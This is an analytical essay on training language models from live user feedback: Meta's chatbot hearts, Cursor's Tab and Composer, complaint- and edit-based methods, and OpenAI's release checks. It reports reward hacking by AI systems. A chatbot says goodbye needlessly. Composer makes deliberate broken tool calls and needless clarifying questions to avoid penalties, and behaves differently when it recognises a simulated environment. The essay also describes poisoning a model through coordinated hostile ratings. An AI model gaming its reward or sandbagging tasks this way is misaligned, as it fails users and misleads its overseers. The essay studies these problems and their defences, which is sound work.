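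This is weak support for training on hearts. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer, in which case getting them to give more hearts wouldn't make them stay. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the effect would be tiny. The estimate is for an increase of 10 percentage points, which is a hundred times the average rate, but the largest increase in Meta's test was from 0.1% to 0.128% of responses. On this estimate, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

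### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. They assembled a million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the response, and a label of 1 if the response had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. A random million would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so they deliberately added more until hearts made up 10% of the examples. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

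L = −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

Here, s is the label and p is the predicted probability of a heart. If the model predicts 10%, the loss is 0.11 when there was no heart and 2.30 when there was one. In the second case, training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a higher probability of a heart for similar responses.

Hearts are 100 times as common in this dataset as in real use, so a predicted probability of 10% corresponds to a real one of about 0.1%. The inflation doesn't affect which of two responses scores higher, which is what matters for training.

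On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data did little to fix this, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

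The scores did predict how users would react to a new model. Han and colleagues gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of the chatbot's model and averaged the scores of each version's responses. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested the versions on real users. With only ten versions, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a strong relationship. However, Meta hadn't trained any of these versions to get high scores from the reward model. A model trained to do that may find responses that score well for the wrong reasons, so the correlation may not hold for it.

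### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion weights. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. Training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Each run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors.

Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness, safety and refusal figures below come from separate tests without live users.

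| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals of test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the losses in helpfulness at about 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of a helpfulness score is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the 16% loss to about 2% without changing the models.

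The difference between two scores is more informative. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of responses, using a formula in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is

1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is the difference between their scores. A typical gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time. For the version with the smaller weight on hearts, the figure is 52%.

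The two new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their responses were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

### Why the model said goodbye

The version with the larger weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye in every reply. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the version with the smaller weight, but that version apparently answered one greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

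This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and that message is often a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The reward model learned this association but didn't distinguish hearts given for the farewell from hearts given for the conversation before it. The chatbot could therefore raise its reward by saying goodbye, however the conversation had gone.

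Reward models usually learn from two responses to the same prompt, whereas hearts come from separate conversations. Han and colleagues had earlier tested whether this mattered. They took a public dataset of paired responses, randomly discarded one from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at choosing the better of two responses was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs. But the test couldn't have revealed the problem with Meta's reward model, which arose because hearts are much more common in some conversations than in others. In the public dataset, the preferred and rejected responses came from the same kinds of conversation.

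The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts. If messages containing it were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The more cheerful tone probably accounts for much of the rest. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so they may have been closing conversations without using the word.

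Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, as with the accuracy threshold in the business-plan example. A farewell would then earn a reward only when the user seemed ready to leave. They haven't tested this, and for now they limit the problem by trying different weights.

### How certain the increases are

To test whether the increases could be chance, Han and colleagues used a standard formula for comparing two rates:

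z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the hearts per prompt for the two versions, p is their average, and N is the number of prompts each version received, which they set at one million. A 9.7% increase, from 1,000 hearts to about 1,097, gives a z of about 2.12, slightly above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The formula treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions at random, and one user can send many prompts. Some people never give hearts, while others give them freely. If ten people who gave ten hearts each happened to get the new version, they would account for the whole difference.

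When each user sends m prompts, this clustering multiplies the variance by

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one user's reactions are, from 0 for no more alike than different users' reactions to 1 for identical. The 9.7% result stops being significant once D exceeds (2.12/1.96)², or about 1.17. If users sent ten prompts each, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough. Han and colleagues don't report either number, but people's habits with emoji probably differ by at least that much. Calculating the uncertainty from each user's total would have avoided the problem.

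The 28% result is much more secure. Its z is about 5.87, so it would remain significant unless clustering increased the variance about ninefold. The 9.7% increase is probably real too, since hearts rose further when the weight was larger, and the reward model's average score rose in both versions, by 18% and 33%. But the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value of 0.034 suggests. Han and colleagues don't report whether either version made people more likely to keep using the chatbot, which was one of the reasons for choosing hearts.

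### A more cautious use of reactions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Meta, describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, write feedback, or continue the conversation within 10 minutes. Only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuing were reliable enough to keep, so the team dropped the others, including hearts, and used these two to select examples for fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the team relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences, because the user data was still noisy after extensive filtering.

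A needless farewell would probably score badly on the second signal, since it encourages the user to leave. But that signal could also reward a model for prolonging a conversation that should end.

Meta ran week-long A/B tests of eight versions of a language model between July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Each version combined several changes, so these results don't show how much the signals from users contributed. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI soon had to withdraw the update.

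### Learning from complaints

Other methods learn from users' complaints and edits. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) train models on what users write after a poor response. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) use the changes users make to a model's drafts. Unlike Meta's work, none of these papers tested the trained models on live users.

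| Work | Feedback | Training objective | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Real users' conversations with ChatGPT | Prefer a new response to the one that disappointed the user | Higher scores on two benchmarks |
| Wang, Su and colleagues | Mostly simulated users, with some real conversations | Answer like the corrected responses, or predict users' criticism | Better than the untrained model in all eight main comparisons |
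| Tucker and colleagues | Simulated edits | Prefer the edited text to the draft | GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries 67% of the time |
| Misra and colleagues | Simulated edits | Copy the edited text, prefer it to the draft, or both | The best method depended on the task and how thoroughly users edited |

DRIFT uses conversations from the WildChat collection. About 12% of them had been labeled, with GPT-4's help, as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. For each response that had disappointed a user, Qwen 2.5, the model being trained, wrote a new one when given the whole conversation, including the complaint. The method assumes the new response is better without checking that it is.

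It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The loss is

L = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−β(c − r)))

where β is a number chosen by the developer. To find c, the method divides the probability that the model gives the chosen response by the probability that a frozen copy gives it, and takes the logarithm. It calculates r in the same way for the rejected response. At first the model and the copy are identical, so c and r are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen response ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49 with β = 0.1.

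After two rounds of this training, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, the test of long requests on which complaints had made one of Liu and colleagues' models worse. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers from two models, Qwen's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. However, its length-adjusted win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the improvement may have come from longer answers.

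It's also unclear how much the complaints contributed. ChatGPT wrote the rejected responses and Qwen wrote the chosen ones, so Qwen may have learned partly to avoid sounding like an older version of ChatGPT. Repeating the training with random ChatGPT responses as the rejected ones would help separate the two effects. Cursor avoids this mismatch by collecting new data from the latest version of its own model every few hours.

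Training on complaints can also make a model worse. Wang, Su and colleagues applied DPO and supervised fine-tuning to two models on four kinds of task, using responses rewritten in light of users' feedback. Each method made the model worse in five of the eight combinations of model and task. In the worst case, DPO reduced a model's score from 46.5 to 32.6.

The complaints a model is least able to predict may be wrong, but they may also contain information the model lacks, so a developer can't simply discard them. Wang, Su and colleagues therefore developed UNO, a method that handles such complaints differently. The model first turns each complaint into rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plainer language and emphasise the practical impact. UNO then groups similar requests and has the model predict the rules without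 seeing the complaints.

If the guesses are close, UNO trains a small add-on to the model's weights for answering that kind of request. If they are far off, or the add-on fails a test, UNO instead trains a critic that predicts what users would object to, and the original model uses the criticism to revise its answer. UNO leaves the original weights unchanged, which limits the damage from bad feedback, but the extra steps make responses take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

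In most of these tests, a language model simulated the user. For the real conversations, another model judged the answers. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that is based on the recorded behaviour of 2.5 million people on an online platform and can also provide rewards. Using recorded behaviour should make a simulator more realistic, but the simulator may also reproduce habits such as giving hearts to farewell messages.

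### Learning from edits

A developer can train a model on a user's edit in three ways. Suppose the model drafts "Please find attached the quarterly sales report" and the user changes it to "Here is the quarterly sales report". The developer can use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write the second version, or DPO to teach it to prefer the second version to the first. The developer can also count the changes and use reinforcement learning to reduce them. Here the user replaced two words and deleted one, so the penalty is three changes divided by the draft's seven words, or 0.43.

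The best choice depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Someone in a hurry may fix one problem and leave the others, producing text that is better than the draft but not worth imitating. In a theoretical analysis, Misra and colleagues assume that a user turns any draft into the ideal text with probability at least γ. A model that perfectly learned to write like the edited texts would then keep at most 1 − γ of its original distance from the ideal. That is at most 20% if γ is 0.8, but up to 90% if γ is 0.1.

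To test this, they had one language model simulate users who edited another model's work according to hidden preferences, such as brevity or a formal greeting. The simulated users were either thorough, correcting everything that didn't match their preferences, or partial, correcting only some of it. The table shows how much a thorough user edited the trained models' work on average, so lower numbers are better.

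| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, copying worked much better when the edits were thorough. Learning preferences depended less on thoroughness for emails, but with thorough edits it produced worse summaries than no training did. Doing both was by far the best approach for summaries, but it barely helped with emails when the edits were partial. Misra and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning on the cost of edits because it was difficult to implement.

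Training a model to prefer edited text over the draft can work even when many of the edits are bad. Tucker and colleagues found that a small model still improved when the edited text was worse than the draft in about 40% of pairs. But those errors weren't coordinated, and people who deliberately give false feedback can make all of it push the model in the same direction.

### Hostile feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who, like any user, can only send messages and rate the responses. The attacker gets the model to sometimes make a false statement and sometimes an accurate one, then rates the false statements highly. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to other people.

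In one experiment, researchers trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile. The model chose a made-up claim about a fictional animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, a model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the hostile ratings. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total, probably because feedback on other subjects doesn't contradict them. The same could happen with a dataset like Meta's. A thousand false hearts would be 1% of 100,000, but if they all concerned one company, they might be most of the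 hearts on that subject.

Multiple-choice questions make the danger look greater than it is. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, small numbers of hostile ratings had little effect on the models' answers about the animal or the news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was a worrying exception, appearing in 60% of answers after just 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest it's easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. They worked with small models and did not filter the feedback, whereas commercial developers may have protections that outsiders can't see.

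Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences, but their results suggest several. A developer could limit how many ratings it uses from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 ratings, and the developer could look for accounts that behave alike. The developer could also discard ratings of responses that the user had dictated, and remove near-identical prompts. Nie and colleagues already remove similar prompts to keep their data varied, and limit each character to 3% of the conversations. Both measures would make it harder to flood the data with one message.

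Another defence is to restrict what the feedback can influence. Han and colleagues considered their heart predictions useful only for tone and style, and relied on the other rewards for helpfulness and safety. This would make it somewhat harder for an attacker to teach the model false facts, although they could still try to change its tone.

Any filter strict enough to stop an attack will probably discard some honest feedback. If hundreds of people suddenly correct the same answer, they may be working together, or the answer may have gone out of date.

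## Updating a model from live use every few hours

Meta trained its chatbot on reactions to earlier versions. Cursor instead collects fresh feedback after each update and uses it to make the next one, several times a day. It started with Tab, a small model that suggests code as people type, then applied a similar method to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. Most of the figures below come from Cursor, which sells both, and it hasn't published the data behind them.

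### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

Cursor Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts what they will do next and, if it's confident enough, displays a suggestion that they can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Sometimes nothing in the code indicates what the programmer will do next, and then even a perfect model should suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter, which Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot when he examined how it worked in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They preferred to train Tab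 itself to withhold suggestions, since it already represented the code in much more detail than a small filter would.

In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so Tab should show nothing. Cursor can choose any other threshold, t, by rewarding acceptances with 1 − t and rejections with −t.

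The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and Tab's ability to jump to other parts of the code and suggest more changes. Including size could counteract the bias towards short suggestions that Mozannar and colleagues found in a model trained on acceptances, but Cursor doesn't publish the formula.

### The policy gradient

To train Tab on these rewards, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means the model itself. The method estimates how to change the model's weights to raise its average reward:

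∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a∣s, θ) · R(s, a)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| s | The state of the programmer's code |
| a | The model's action: a particular suggestion, or none |
| π(a∣s, θ) | The probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s |
| R(s, a) | The reward for that action |
| J(θ) | The model's average reward |
| ∇ | The change in the weights that would increase the next quantity fastest |
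| E | The average over real states and the actions the model takes in them |

For each suggestion, training calculates the change to the weights that would make it more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. An acceptance pushes the weights in that direction, and a rejection pushes them a third as hard in the opposite direction. Training then moves the weights by a small multiple of the average of these changes.

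Suppose the probability that Tab shows a certain suggestion depends on a single number, x, and equals 1/(1 + e^−x). When x is 0, the probability is 50%. If programmers accept the suggestion 10% of the time, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.25), or −0.0375. Adding that to x lowers the probability to 49.1%, and further steps would keep lowering it. If programmers accepted the suggestion 40% of the time, the first step would raise the probability to 50.9%.

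Showing no suggestion gives a reward of 0, so in this simple version it adds nothing to the average, and Tab learns only from the suggestions it shows. If Tab stopped making a certain kind of suggestion altogether, it couldn't learn that programmers would now welcome that kind. Policy gradient methods therefore need some randomness in the model's actions.

The formula also requires on-policy data, meaning actions taken by the same version of the model that is being trained. Suppose the old version makes suggestion A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the new version does the reverse. Most of the old version's data would then be about a suggestion the new one rarely makes. A developer could correct for this by counting each B nine times and each A as a ninth, but a few unusual reactions to B would then have a large influence.

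Cursor avoids the problem by releasing each new version to users and collecting their reactions. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests, although many would produce no suggestion.

### What Tab's results mean

Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. It doesn't give the accept rates or say whether 28% is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. The two readings imply very different accept rates for the new model. The table assumes that users accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions.

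| | Old model | New model, if 28% is relative | New model, if 28% means points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 100 | 79 | 79 |
| Accepted | 25 | 25 | 42 |
| Rejected | 75 | 54 | 37 |

The relative reading is more likely, because Cursor says its chart of the results shows "percentage improvement". On that reading, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, whatever the original accept rate, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefited by having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

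Holding back suggestions may not fully explain the higher accept rate. If the new model had hidden 21% of the old model's suggestions, and users would have rejected every one of them, the accept rate would have risen by about 27%. But real filters make mistakes, and users had accepted almost 9% of the suggestions that Mozannar and colleagues' filter would have hidden. So some of Tab's remaining suggestions probably became more acceptable too, because they were either better or shorter. These figures don't show whether programmers finished their work faster or wrote better code.

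RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the method. The team adapted Continue, an open-source programming assistant, to report a rejection if the user didn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The team couldn't use GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, because a live request gets only one. They instead used an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

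But it didn't have enough real users, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on a separate test, beating the 6.5 scored by a model with 32 billion weights. Because a language model provided the scores, the experiment doesn't show whether real acceptances would have worked as well.

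### Why Composer needs real users

Composer can read and edit files, run commands and search the web, and one request may lead to dozens of actions. It is trained mostly in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that training compares several attempts at each task, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. That division would greatly magnify trivial differences between equally correct attempts.

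A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite accurately, but it is less accurate at reproducing how the programmer behaves. Real users change their minds, leave out details and notice problems that no automatic test covers. Another model can simulate the user, but its mistakes then become part of the training.

Simulations have another weakness, according to Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he said that the model can sometimes recognise an artificial environment and behave differently, trying tricks that might earn a better reward. Training on live sessions avoids both problems.

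But live training is inefficient. A real request produces only one attempt, so if it fails, the developer can't tell whether the model did badly or the task was unusually hard. Cursor needs very large batches of sessions to average out this noise. Processors also sit idle until users react, whereas in simulated training they can keep working on slightly outdated attempts.

Failures also do more harm in live training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, pointed out in the same interview that a failed simulation wastes only computing time, but a failed live session gives a customer a bad experience. Customers would also stop using a poor model, leaving it without feedback. Cursor therefore uses simulations to teach Composer to reason and use tools, and starts live training only once the model is good enough to release.

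### Composer's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's live training as of March 2026. Each cycle has five steps.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts the users' behaviour into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench.
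5. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Data from earlier versions would make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps users.

The tests in step 4 should catch a sudden decline but could miss a slow one. At full speed, Cursor could release about 34 versions in a week. If each scored 0.1 percentage points lower than the last, no single comparison would raise concern, but the total loss would be 3.4 points. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the trend. Jackson and colleagues mention only the risk that a version is worse than the one before it.

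Frequent releases also make faults harder to reproduce. One Hacker News commenter complained that users would be debugging "against a moving target". If the same request works in the morning and fails in the afternoon, a programmer can't easily tell whether the model has changed or the morning's answer was lucky.

### Composer's A/B test

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The results were as follows.

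| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't report how many people took part, how long the test lasted, the original rates or the margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or absolute.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe similar measurements in Cursor's other A/B tests. Cursor checks what share of the agent's code remains after fixed periods. It also uses a language model to classify whether users' replies suggest they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a good sign, and pasting in an error message is a bad one.

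The improvements are probably small in absolute terms. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied reply and the change was relative, the new rate would be about 9.7%, or one fewer such reply per 320 requests. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 142,000 requests for each version, and more if many came from the same people. Cursor has enough traffic for that, but outsiders can't check whether it used enough requests.

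Small changes may still be worthwhile by the standards of such tests. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) describes Cursor's test of a tool that lets an agent search code by meaning. Users kept 0.3% more code overall when the agent had the tool, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Dissatisfied follow-ups were 2.2% more common without it. If Cursor measured these outcomes the same way in both tests, live training helped at least as much as this tool, although not every request in the earlier test needed a search.

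### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Live training also taught Composer to game its reward. In the first case, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made a broken tool call. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. A discarded example effectively scores 0, so a broken call has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

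Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as making these broken calls deliberately, but training could produce the habit without any intention. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, other actions, including broken calls, become more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, as a failed attempt does, an honest attempt can never score lower.

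In the second case, Composer asked unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask for clarification when a request was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, since guessing can lead to unrequested edits that annoy users. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Cursor doesn't explain, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits.

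Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, but hasn't published the new reward. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. With the scores above, a penalty of 0.4 would make asking worthwhile only when the chance of a successful edit was below 30%. If the penalty were too large, Composer would go back to guessing.

Both hacks use the same logic that makes Tab hold back a poor suggestion.

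| Model | Option that scored 0 | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tab | Showing no suggestion | They keep typing without an interruption |
| Composer | Making a broken tool call | A task they asked for may fail |
| Composer | Asking a question | They have to reply before any work gets done, even if the request was clear |

Programmers lose little when Tab suggests nothing, because they haven't asked it for anything. Composer responds to requests, so a neutral score for avoiding the task is too high. Composer was avoiding penalties, whereas Meta's chatbot earned extra reward by saying goodbye.

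Unnecessary questions could even make A/B test results look better. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, and users keep 90% of the 70 easy ones and half of the 30 risky ones, or 78% overall. If it asks questions instead of making six of the risky edits, users keep 79.8% of the remaining 94. That is a 2.3% relative increase, almost exactly what Cursor reported, with no improvement in the code. Asking a question is also usually quicker than editing, and the user's answer may not sound dissatisfied. Cursor doesn't give the editing rate for each group or say whether the test ran before or after the fix, so we can't tell whether the hack caused its results.

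### Do reward hacks become bug reports?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users who want their work done will object. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

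Their examples give this argument only limited support. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the broken tool calls were discovered. Users could easily have overlooked both, because a question can seem considerate and tools fail for many ordinary reasons.

Cursor's monitors are more likely to detect such patterns. Heule and Katz describe alerts that compare the rate of each kind of tool error with the usual rate for that tool and model. These should catch a sudden increase in broken calls, but they might miss a gradual one if Cursor calculates the usual rate from recent data, because that rate would rise too. Cursor also has an agent search its logs every week for new or growing problems.

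Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model was putting long passages of reasoning into code comments or using only the terminal, and added rewards to correct such habits. Automated monitors also caught the tricks that Composer 2.5 used in simulated tasks. In the published cases, then, much of the benefit attributed to real users seems to have come from monitoring.

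Jackson and colleagues also reason that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. That follows by definition, but users don't always know when they've received bad code. If Composer weakened a failing test, the program would appear to work, and the user might keep the edit and move on to the next feature. Both of Cursor's main signals would then record a success.

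Another commenter on Hacker News suggested that people sometimes accept flawed code because fixing it is more work than keeping it. Training on those acceptances would favour code that is just good enough to leave alone. Cursor checks whether the code is kept, but that solves only part of the problem, because people may still leave flawed code alone later. A third commenter wanted developers to check whether the code was still running two months later and how many incidents it had caused. This would be much better evidence, but Cursor could have released nearly 300 newer versions of the model by then.

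Malicious users are another concern. One commenter asked whether a small group could teach the model to recommend a harmful software library by repeatedly choosing it. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a few hundred hostile ratings were enough to make a small model write insecure code, which suggests the danger is real. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any protection against this. A short update cycle would let the damage reach other users sooner, but it would also let Cursor release a fix quickly.

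### When feedback takes days

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected such quick feedback to become less common as agents took on longer tasks and returned to the user only every few hours. They thought the feedback would be clearer, because the user would be judging a complete result.

Some tasks already last much longer than a five-hour update cycle. Cursor reports that agents in its trial of long-running work commonly ran for more than a day, and one customer described a 52-hour task. Cursor could go through ten versions of the model during a task that long. It would have to either train the latest version on feedback about a much older one or wait for the task to finish before updating. Cassano expects to have to lengthen the cycle again.

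The model would also have fewer judgements to learn from. A programmer who reviewed an edit every 15 minutes would make 208 judgements in 52 hours, but one who reviewed a 52-hour task only when it was finished may make just one. If that judgement is negative, it doesn't identify which of the agent's decisions was at fault. Hints like those Cursor used for Composer 2.5 could correct a single step, but someone or something would have to find the faulty step first, and a user given 151,000 lines may not read enough of them to help find it.

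This may get harder. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes a newer Cursor product that tracks a project over months and delegates tasks to thousands of agents. Users can still comment on parts of a project as they go, but people will never directly judge many of the agents' decisions.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Live training suits this because the feedback comes from the people who will use the model. However, it needs a lot of data. If an organisation supplied 1% of Composer's traffic, collecting as much data as Composer's full traffic provides would take 100 times as long.

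It's unclear how much Cursor still relies on live training. Cassano said that Cursor was using it a few weeks after the launch of Composer 2, but the announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention it. Neither does *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor's announcement of a model it trained with SpaceXAI. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of programmers working with agents. For reinforcement learning, the announcement describes only difficult tasks in artificial environments, which large groups of agents built and tested. The training data also accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, one of the tests that Composer's updates had to pass.

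SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and later renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Live training could continue under the new name, but none of these announcements shows that it has.

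## Deciding whether to release an update

Cursor relied mainly on automatic tests to decide whether a new version of Composer was ready. At OpenAI, people make the final decision on ChatGPT updates, and they sometimes have to choose between good test results and a colleague's sense that something is wrong. In April 2025 they trusted the results and released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the mistake that describe the company's release checks in unusual detail.

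### What each check can show

OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them into one updated model. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it then put each combined model through offline evaluations, safety tests, hands-on testing by staff and a small A/B test. A developer can also release a model in stages, monitor its use, and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

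| Step | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Whether the model is better or worse at maths, coding, chat and so on | Any behaviour for which nobody wrote a test |
| Safety tests | Whether the model helps people do harm, and how it handles subjects such as suicide | Harm that builds up over weeks of friendly conversation |
| Vibe checks | How the model feels to experienced staff, including faults nobody expected | Rare faults, and faults that staff don't mind |
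| Small A/B test | Whether users rate the model higher, prefer its answers or use it more | Rare or slow harm, and faults that users enjoy |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only with more users or more kinds of use | Problems that take longer to appear than each stage lasts |
| Monitoring | Changes in whatever the developer measures | Harm that nobody is looking for |
| Rollback | Whether the problem disappears with the new version | Faults that the old version shares |

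Developers can easily repeat offline evaluations and give two versions exactly the same test. But the scores are unreliable if the test is flawed. OpenAI had to correct some of the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

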